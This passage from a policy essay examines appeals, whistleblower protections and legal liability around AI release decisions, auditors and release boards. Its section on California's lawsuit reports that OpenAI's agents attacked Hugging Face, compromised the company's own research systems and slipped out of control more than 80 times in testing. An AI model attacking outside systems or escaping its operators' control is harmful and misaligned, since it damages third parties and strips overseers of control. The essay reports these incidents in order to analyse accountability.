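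4. An impartial reviewer: someone who didn't make the decision, and has no stake in it, looks at it again.
5. A time limit: the reviewer has to answer by a known date.
6. A remedy: the reviewer can change the outcome.

Someone who doesn't know the reasons has to guess what to rebut, so a weak second element also weakens the third.

### The company under audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions. In practice, correction and influence are hard to separate. Before publication, OpenAI reviewed METR's assessment of how the company had tested its downloadable model, gpt-oss. METR (2025) reported that its conclusions stayed the same but that it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had followed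 up on a recommendation about its danger thresholds. The removal was a small loss, but OpenAI requested it because it treats such drafts as confidential, not because the passage contained a factual error.

A frontier company hardly needs a formal appeal today, because it can publish a rebuttal and release its model anyway. It would need one if a law let an evaluator block a release. That appeal could be based on the rules for certification. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for firms that certify management systems, requires each firm to have an appeals process. The people who did the audit or made the decision can't handle the appeal, and the firm can't penalise a client for appealing. The reviewer may still work for the firm, but a dissatisfied client can then complain to the body that accredited the firm.

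*Article 44*, on the European Commission's website, requires the EU's notified bodies to act proportionately and give reasons when they suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate. The company can keep its certificate if it fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. An appeal procedure "shall be available", but the article doesn't specify who hears the appeal or how quickly.

It also doesn't specify who may appeal. The procedure covers decisions "on conformity certificates issued", and a company has no reason to appeal against its own certificate. The phrase may therefore allow others, such as a consumer group, to argue that a system should have failed. Nobody has had much chance to test this, because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

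### Users and researchers

When OpenAI warns a user or suspends or closes an account, it sends a notice and tells the user to look there for the reason. The user can then follow an appeal link. For a warning or permanent closure, OpenAI asks users to explain why they think it made a mistake. It does not guarantee that it will restore the account, and its help page gives no deadline and mentions no reviewer outside the company.

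Anthropic lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service. To appeal, a banned user logs in with the closed account and fills in a form. The Safeguards team, which also designs the systems that detect violations, reviews the appeal. Anthropic sets no deadline for replying and warns that replies are taking longer than usual. Banned users can delete their accounts, and most can export at least some of their data, so they need not lose all their work if a ban is mistaken.

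Anthropic publishes figures on its bans. The table combines the figures in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with its figures for the previous six months.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

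Appeals per ban hardly changed, but appeals succeeded about three times as often. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The figures don't show which, or how many of the other bans were wrong. About 96 per cent of banned accounts produced no appeal. Many of these probably belonged to spammers, but some may have belonged to people who gave up.

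OpenAI may issue a warning for attempts to bypass its safety filters, but safety researchers make such attempts to test safeguards. A researcher can explain this in an appeal, but the company hearing it may not welcome the research. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are rules that protect good-faith safety research as long as the researcher follows established practice. A reviewer would then apply that standard instead of deciding whether the researcher seemed sincere.

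Someone who is refused access to a restricted model has even fewer ways to challenge the decision. Neither company's appeals page covers such a refusal. A hospital that Anthropic left out of the Claude Mythos Preview programme could ask again, but it had no published criteria to cite in its request.

### Employees

Employees are often the only people who learn of a bad release decision in time to object. Companies have internal channels for objections, and SB 53, a 2025 California law, adds legal protection for employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer can't punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. It also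 can't use a contract to stop them from making these reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

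SB 53's whistleblower protections have two large gaps. First, they may not cover an engineer who works on the product and discovers a danger, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect reports of illegal conduct. Second, they cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to outside evaluators, so an employee who gives METR confidential information can't rely on them. This second gap matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed three researchers over information they shared with outsiders.

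SB 53 also protects the employee's job, but it doesn't reopen the decision. If an engineer thinks Larch is too dangerous and the release board disagrees, she can tell the Attorney General. The law lets the Attorney General seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives no one new power to stop the release.

### People harmed by a released model

Suppose criminals use a newly released model to break into a small hospital's systems. The hospital was not a customer of the AI company, did not know that a release board was meeting, and could not have submitted evidence. It may be able to sue for damages, but only after the attack.

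The EU gives outsiders slightly more recourse. Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. They don't have to show that they were harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision, reasons or an answer by a set date. Because the complaint must allege an infringement, the hospital can't use Article 85 if the developer obeyed the law but misjudged the risk.

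The European Commission, rather than a national authority, enforces the duties that apply to general-purpose models themselves. Article 89 gives only downstream providers, meaning businesses that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, a right to complain about breaches of these duties. The hospital would not qualify unless it were a downstream provider.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Private companies can set up better appeals than these, and Meta has done so for decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, reviews cases in which users have exhausted Meta's own appeals, as well as cases that Meta refers. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on whether a post stays up, unless doing so would break the law.

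Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta funds a trust and appoints the trustees. The trust owns a company that employs the staff and holds the members' contracts. Existing members vote on new ones, and the company's managers formally appoint them. A member can be removed only for breaching the code of conduct, and removal requires a two-thirds vote and the consent of the managers and trustees. Meta can't take back money it has given to the trust, but it uses the trust's annual reports to decide how much to give next.

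Meta's payments to the Oversight Board were $130 million at the launch, $150 million in 2022 and $13 million in 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* describes the last payment as a top-up that extends the funding to 2028, so the amounts aren't directly comparable. Meta can't punish the Board for a ruling by withdrawing money the Board already has, but the Board still depends on Meta to renew its funding, much as evaluators depend on being invited back.

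The procedure of Meta's Oversight Board has nearly all the elements of a fair challenge. The user submits a statement, and Meta must provide the case history and the reasons for its decision. A five-member panel decides the case, and the Board publishes the ruling with its reasons and any dissents. The Board has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90, or within 30 in urgent cases.

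Very few appeals to Meta's Oversight Board lead to a decision. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or roughly one decision for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65, Meta had already admitted its mistake. The Board picks cases that raise issues affecting many users, so it works more like a supreme court than an ordinary court of appeal.

The Oversight Board's influence on people whose cases it does not hear depends on its recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but need not follow. MediaPost reported that Meta had implemented about 75 per cent of them, but the Board's own figure, 74 per cent, includes work in progress and things that Meta says it already does. Published evidence showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 of the 317 recommendations made up to August 2025 and partly implemented 47, about a third in total.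 It had declined 46, and omitted or reframed 26.

Even so, the recommendations have probably helped more people than the rulings. One led Meta to let users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short lesson. In three months of 2025, nearly 3 million people started the lesson and more than 80 per cent finished it. Another improved the notices Meta sends when it removes content after a government report. According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), notification rates rose over a year by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram.

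Meta's Oversight Board only recently began to review account bans. The Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* summarises the first ruling, which upheld a ban on an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted threats against a journalist. But the Board criticised Meta's process, saying slow reviews had left the journalist exposed and deprived the user of chances to correct his behaviour. It called for detailed reasons, a chance to appeal in writing, and priority for human review in borderline cases. Meta welcomed the decision and promised to review the recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

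Meta itself referred both that case and the second, which the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced on 2 December. In the second case, the banned user had not appealed. Meta deserves some credit for inviting scrutiny of its bans, but a company that chooses which of its decisions are reviewed can leave out the embarrassing ones.

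### Dispute bodies in the EU

Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, national authorities certify independent dispute bodies, and users can ask one of these to review a platform's decision at the platform's expense. The bodies must be impartial and charge users nothing or a nominal fee (Hughes 2026, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, the largest of the bodies that have published detailed figures. It covers six social media platforms but no AI chatbots.

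Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took an average of 65 days each. Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. People mainly bring disputes they expect to win, so this figure doesn't show that platforms get most decisions wrong.

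The Centre ruled for the user by default in 72 per cent of its decisions because the platform had not supplied the content. The problem was worst for account bans. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review the content in fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in 35 per cent of those.

A default win often achieves nothing, because the rulings don't bind the platforms, which only have to engage with the process in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where two of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases, which appear to include many it decided without seeing the content. TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended about 90 per cent of the time, and Meta about 13 per cent. On Meta's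 platforms, fewer than 7 per cent of complainants got what they wanted.

Users choose the dispute body and platforms pay it, so a body that often sides with users may attract more cases and more fees. Auditors have the opposite incentive, because they may attract clients by being lenient with companies. Nobody has shown that the dispute bodies' incentive distorts their rulings, but it is a reason not to treat high reversal rates as proof of bad moderation.

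Appeals inside the platforms correct far more mistakes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions internally in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30 per cent. Public enforcement can make such appeals fairer. In October 2025, the Commission found that Facebook and Instagram's system did not let users explain why they disagreed or submit evidence. In November 2026, it bound Meta to its promise to add a text box and allow up to three attachments (tv3.lt, *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES*).

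### Should release decisions be open to appeal?

AI companies have three good arguments against appeals. Release decisions are urgent, because a lead over rivals may last only a few months. They are technical, so a panel of generalists could easily get them wrong. And much of the evidence is secret, sometimes because disclosing it would help attackers.

When a release is urgent, a panel could review the decision afterward. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days. The panel could therefore take 30 days, the Oversight Board's limit for urgent cases, without delaying the launch. Decisions to release a model such as gpt-oss need review beforehand, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Review after release also can't undo an attack that happened in the meantime, though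 it can improve the criteria for the next model.

The technical objection is weaker if the panel reviews how the company made its decision rather than deciding again whether the model is safe. The panel can check whether the company followed its own framework, considered the evidence against release, and gave reasons that support its conclusion. Courts often review the scientific decisions of public agencies in this way. The drawback is that the panel would uphold a bad judgement if it was well documented.

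Secrecy is harder to deal with, because people can't rebut evidence they haven't seen. A confidential panel could read everything and publish its reasons without the dangerous details, but the people challenging the decision still couldn't answer the secret evidence. British courts face the same problem in national security cases and sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer who sees the evidence on behalf of the excluded party but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. A special advocate is an imperfect substitute for a chance to answer the evidence, though much better than nothing. The panel would also need a legal right to the evidence, or it could end up like Appeals Centre Europe, ruling on cases it can't examine.

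Rivals might also use appeals to delay each other's launches. A panel could discourage this by hearing only challenges that bring new evidence or identify a specific breach of the framework. The caseload should be manageable because each frontier company makes only a few major releases a year. A panel the size of the Oversight Board, which has to turn away nearly everyone who appeals to it, could review every frontier release.

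### The Astra release

OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026 shows how far current practice is from this. The table presents the release from the perspective of a hospital that has old software and fears Astra will help criminals break in.

| Element | What existed | What the hospital lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public posts on 7 August and 1 September, before the general release | Little |
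| Reasons | Test results, including how often Astra refused forbidden cyber requests | An explanation of why the safeguards were "sufficient", and the name of whoever decided |
| Chance to answer | Testing by evaluators that OpenAI had chosen | A formal way to submit evidence |
| Impartial reviewer | The Safety and Security Committee | A right to ask the committee for a review |
| Time limit | None for outside objections | A date by which it would get an answer |
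| Remedy | The committee's power to halt a release | Any way to trigger that power |

The hospital had notice and some of the reasons, but none of the other four elements. The committee is the most promising place to add the missing elements, because it already has the power to act and seems to use it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models, and that its requests for more data had held up others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, reports that he described no pushback from the company. This is more than Kolter would tell reporters in 2025. But when and why the committee asked for the delays is still not public, so the hospital couldn't cite an earlier case to argue that Astra deserved the same treatment.

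OpenAI could easily have given the hospital a chance to answer. It could have spent the 25 days between its two posts collecting evidence from hospitals, banks and software maintainers, then passed that evidence to the committee and published a reply with its decision.

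## Who answers when an auditor or a board is wrong?

If a model causes harm after an auditor passed it and a release board approved it, the company that released it is most likely to pay. The auditor usually owes a duty of care only to its client, and directors answer mainly to stockholders.

Suppose criminals use Larch to shut down a hospital's computers for two weeks. The hospital loses $20 million, and a patient dies because her ambulance has to go elsewhere. An outside evaluator had reported that Larch's safeguards were adequate, and the release board had relied on the report. The hospital and the patient's family can sue the developer, but they will probably have to show that it was careless or that Larch was defective, and that this caused the harm even though criminals carried out the attack. In California, the developer could cite the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.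 Claims against the evaluator or the people who approved the release would be even harder to win.

### To whom does an auditor owe a duty of care?

An auditor's contract is with the company, which can sue over careless work but has little reason to complain about a mistake in its favour. In *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, notes that outsiders may be more willing than a complicit client to sue the auditor.

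American courts have long been wary of negligence claims against auditors by third parties who relied on their work. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on a balance sheet certified by accountants, but the borrower was insolvent. New York's highest court held that the lender couldn't recover from the accountants for negligence, though it could for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

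Many states now let an outsider sue if the auditor knew that this person, or a small group, would rely on the report for a particular deal. California's supreme court held in 1992 that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client, but made an exception for people the auditor specifically meant to influence. An evaluator that posts its report publicly online has no small group in mind, so the hospital would probably lose.

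Those cases are about lost money, and courts are more willing to compensate physical injury. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. The patient's family may therefore have a better claim than the hospital. They would still have to show that the evaluator's mistake made a difference. The evaluator could not have stopped the release, so it can argue that the board would have gone ahead anyway, but an auditor with a legal veto would not have that defence.

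### What contracts and disclaimers do

Audit contracts often cap what the auditor can owe the client, for example at the size of the fee. The cap doesn't bind outsiders, who never agreed to it, so the auditor may also ask for an indemnity, a promise that the client will pay if an outsider sues. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long held that a financial auditor with such a promise from its client is not independent, because it has less reason to be careful. However, a small AI evaluator might not survive a large lawsuit without an indemnity.

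An auditor can use disclaimers to limit claims from people who read its report. It may state that the report is for the company's use only, or that it covers only the tests it describes. This won't defeat every claim, but it makes it harder to argue that relying on the report was reasonable. Some disclaimers are also good practice. When METR lists the evidence it could not see or publish, it protects itself and tells readers how far to trust the conclusion. It is harder to defend a company that advertises an outside check when the report's small print tells everyone not to rely on it.

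An auditor can also wrongly call a safe model dangerous, and the developer may then lose sales and sue. California law lets courts quickly dismiss weak lawsuits over speech on public issues, which should help an evaluator that has evidence for its findings. But even a short case costs money, which is one reason the AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to promise not to sue over unflattering results.

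### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

The best-known case about a careless certifier involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. EU law required PIP to have a certificate from a notified body, and it hired the German testing firm TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV examined PIP's quality system and the design documents for its implants. PIP filled many of the implants with industrial silicone, which was cheaper than the medical-grade silicone listed in those documents. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. TÜV did not test the implants or read PIP's business records. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

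Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a certifier, and the EU court answered in February 2017:

- A notified body's duties exist to protect patients.
- It has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records.
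- If it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to do its job.
- National law decides whether patients can get damages from a certifier that fails in its duties.

The last point led to opposite results. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim that June, holding that TÜV had been entitled to rely on PIP's documents. In a later case, it left open the possibility that patients could sue, depending on the facts.

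The French courts took longer. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal again found TÜV negligent. According to Langenbucher, the French rulings made compensation possible for thousands of victims, but by then more than a decade had passed since the fraud was discovered, and arguments over individual claims continued.

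Both outcomes are defensible, because the German court judged TÜV by the job it had agreed to do, while the French courts asked whether a careful certifier would have done more. EU rules adopted after the scandal require unannounced visits, so a certifier in TÜV's position today would have a much weaker defence.

An AI auditor that works from documents the company has chosen can be deceived in the same way. The equivalent of PIP's invoices might be the logs that show whether a safeguard was running. Reading them takes little effort, so an auditor that has access and doesn't read them should be held accountable. But if the company refuses access and the auditor says so in its report, most of the blame belongs to the company.

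The EU's AI Act doesn't settle who would pay. It requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher finds it unclear whether that insurance must cover injured outsiders, and thinks it more likely covers only claims by the AI company. The EU's revised product liability law treats AI developers, but not their certifiers, as manufacturers.

### Rating agencies after 2008

Credit rating agencies gave their top grades to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. The sellers had paid for the ratings. Investors who sued in the United States often struggled, partly because courts treated ratings as opinions, which the constitution protects as free speech. Federal and state authorities had more success. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle their claims in 2015, and Moody's paid about $864 million two years later.

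In 2010, Congress tried to make credit rating agencies more careful by removing their exemption from expert liability for ratings quoted in a prospectus. The agencies responded by refusing to let anyone quote their ratings. Federal rules required ratings in the prospectuses for some securities, so the market for those securities stopped, and within days the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the requirement. A similar standoff could occur in AI if a law required a private verifier's approval and also exposed the verifier to huge claims. Verifiers might refuse to sign, and officials would come under pressure to waive the rule.

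In 2013 the EU chose a milder rule that lets investors sue a rating agency for intentional or grossly negligent breaches. The agencies stayed in business, but sellers still generally pay for ratings and a few firms still dominate the market.

### Who can sue the people who approved a release?

A release board such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of employees. Someone harmed by its advice would normally sue the company, which has far more money than the committee's members. Directors can be personally liable, but mostly to the company.

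OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, and they must not ignore the warnings it produces. Stockholders can sue directors who fail in these duties, but these suits, which lawyers call *Caremark* claims after a 1996 case, are hard to win because the stockholder has to show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

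The leading modern case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), arose after three people died from eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. The board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety, and Delaware's supreme court let the stockholders' lawsuit proceed. Two years later, another Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing rather than to the crash victims' families, because the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf.

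Under these cases, an AI company's directors would be exposed to liability if they never asked about catastrophic misuse. The duty of oversight does much less to hold directors accountable when they ask and then make a bad decision. If a board reads a frank report that estimates a 1 per cent chance of disaster and approves the release anyway, it has monitored the risk, and courts rarely second-guess a business decision that breaks no law. In 2023 a Delaware court confirmed that officers also owe this duty, which matters because chief executives make most release decisions.

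Both companies are also public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, so other people affected by the company's conduct cannot. The stockholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $1 trillion, 2 per cent is $20 billion. Once Anthropic lists its shares, many more investors will be able to sue, although some may want the company to be less cautious.

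Even then, a court will accept the directors' balance if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something no sensible person would approve. Public-benefit status therefore mainly protects directors who delay a profitable model for safety's sake, and does little to punish those who don't.

State officials have more room to act. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can press OpenAI to keep the commitments it made when it restructured, while outsiders can only ask them to do so. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged California to revisit its agreement with OpenAI because of evidence from the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). In a separate case over harm to the public, the Florida Attorney General is trying to hold Sam Altman personally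 liable for allegedly reckless and wilful conduct as chief executive.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on a law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

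The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet proved them. OpenAI has already admitted some of them.

| Claim in the complaint | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July | OpenAI acknowledges it |
| Agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI acknowledges that they compromised parts of its research systems |
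| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state attributes this figure to OpenAI |
| The Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and secure test environments | Allegation |
| OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation | Allegation; OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively |

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure of 80 counts cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

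On obstruction, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, he also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a risky defence because, if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it.

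The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every misleading statement to a customer as a violation. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably have more effect than either penalty.

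The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. California courts have accepted public nuisance claims against makers of lead paint, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021, partly because it thought the claim stretched the law too far.

If the lawsuit goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its staff testify. Whatever the result, this could produce evidence that METR's narrower, voluntary investigation did not.

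### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

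The FTC has announced no finding against either company, and investigating a company is not the same as accusing it. If the FTC found deception, it could seek an order against the company, but it generally can't fine a first offender under its main law. Heavy fines usually come later, if the company breaks the order.

The investigation also covers METR, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. The public doesn't know whether the FTC suspects METR of anything or just wants its evidence. The FTC's main law mostly excludes genuine nonprofits, so METR may be more useful to the agency as a witness than as a target. Even so, answering a federal agency's demands takes lawyers and staff time that a small evaluator might not have.

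TRUSTe, a commercial certifier, sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked the sites every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of those checks, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The FTC only had to compare what TRUSTe claimed to do with what it did. It didn't have to show that any website was unsafe or that a particular customer had relied on a seal. The same approach would be a practical way to hold commercial AI auditors to account while experts still disagree about how to measure the risks.

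### Would strict liability make auditors more careful?

Under strict liability, an auditor would pay for certain harms even if it had been careful. Some finance scholars have proposed versions of this rule for auditors and rating agencies, often with a cap on damages. Courts wouldn't have to decide what a careful auditor would have done, and the auditor couldn't use its contract with the client to avoid liability. The auditor would also charge risky clients more, which might persuade some to behave better or leave the market.

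Langenbucher argues that the rule would fit AI auditors badly, for several reasons:

- Terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled meaning, so auditors often have to predict how others will later interpret the law.
- An auditor typically sees only part of a system, while the developer sees all of it and can prevent harm more cheaply.
- People tend to read a certificate as approval of the whole product, even when the auditor checked one feature, and may expect compensation for things it never examined.
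- Unpredictable lawsuits make insurance expensive and push nervous auditors to demand precautions that aren't worth their cost.

The second reason seems the strongest. The first applies at least as much to ordinary negligence, because a court can't easily decide whether an auditor was careless when nobody agrees on what counts as careful work. None of the four is a good excuse for an auditor who reports, without checking, that a filter was on.

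Langenbucher would rely instead on accreditation and disclosure. Under an accreditation system modeled on the EU's for notified bodies, auditors would have to meet rules on independence and competence before starting work. Companies would also need a committee, or directors with enough technical knowledge, to help auditors and managers understand each other.

Auditors would publish their general methods and standards so that rivals, researchers and officials could criticise them. For each company, they would publish only a certificate or score and an explanation of what they had tested, but not how the company met the requirements. Langenbucher accepts that disclosure would make an auditor's private methods less valuable and might fix immature methods in place.

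This is a sensible plan for the audits Langenbucher mostly discusses, such as checks on credit-scoring software. It is less suited to frontier models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was low, but for a different reason, and a score of "low" would hide that difference. Accreditation also would not compensate the hospital that Larch's users attacked, so someone still has to be liable for the damage.

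### Protecting evaluators without excusing them

A single lawsuit could ruin a small evaluator. Suppose it charges $500,000 to assess a model and faces a 1 per cent chance that a court will order it to pay $100 million for harm the model later causes. Its expected liability is $1 million, twice its fee. It will turn down the work unless the developer pays much more or an insurer takes on the risk. If it has only $3 million in the bank, the victims will never receive most of the $100 million.

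If two or three of the organisations that can test AI models for scheming stopped work, there might be nobody left to do it, and the remaining auditors could be large consultancies with other business to protect. Losing auditors isn't always so harmful. The small firms that left American financial auditing after the 2002 reforms tended to be worse than those that stayed, and thousands of accountants were available to take over their clients.

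Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for researchers and would extend them to auditors who follow established best practices. They want to avoid a "liability gap", in which victims have nobody to sue. The simplest way to avoid one is to leave the developer fully liable, since it built the model, chose to release it and usually has the most money. An auditor could qualify for protection by disclosing its conflicts of interest, stating what it did not examine and keeping its working papers for inspection. It would lose that protection if it lied, ignored obvious warning signs or reported checks it had never made.

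It is hard to decide whose best practices should count. AEF-1 is the obvious candidate, but evaluators wrote it, so a safe harbour based on it would let them set the terms of their own immunity. A public body should approve the standard first. Until one does, legislators could cap damages for ordinary mistakes at a multiple of the auditor's fee and leave damages for recklessness uncapped. If the cap rose with the auditor's revenue, a firm the size of Accenture would still have a reason to be careful, and a nonprofit with 20 staff could afford insurance.
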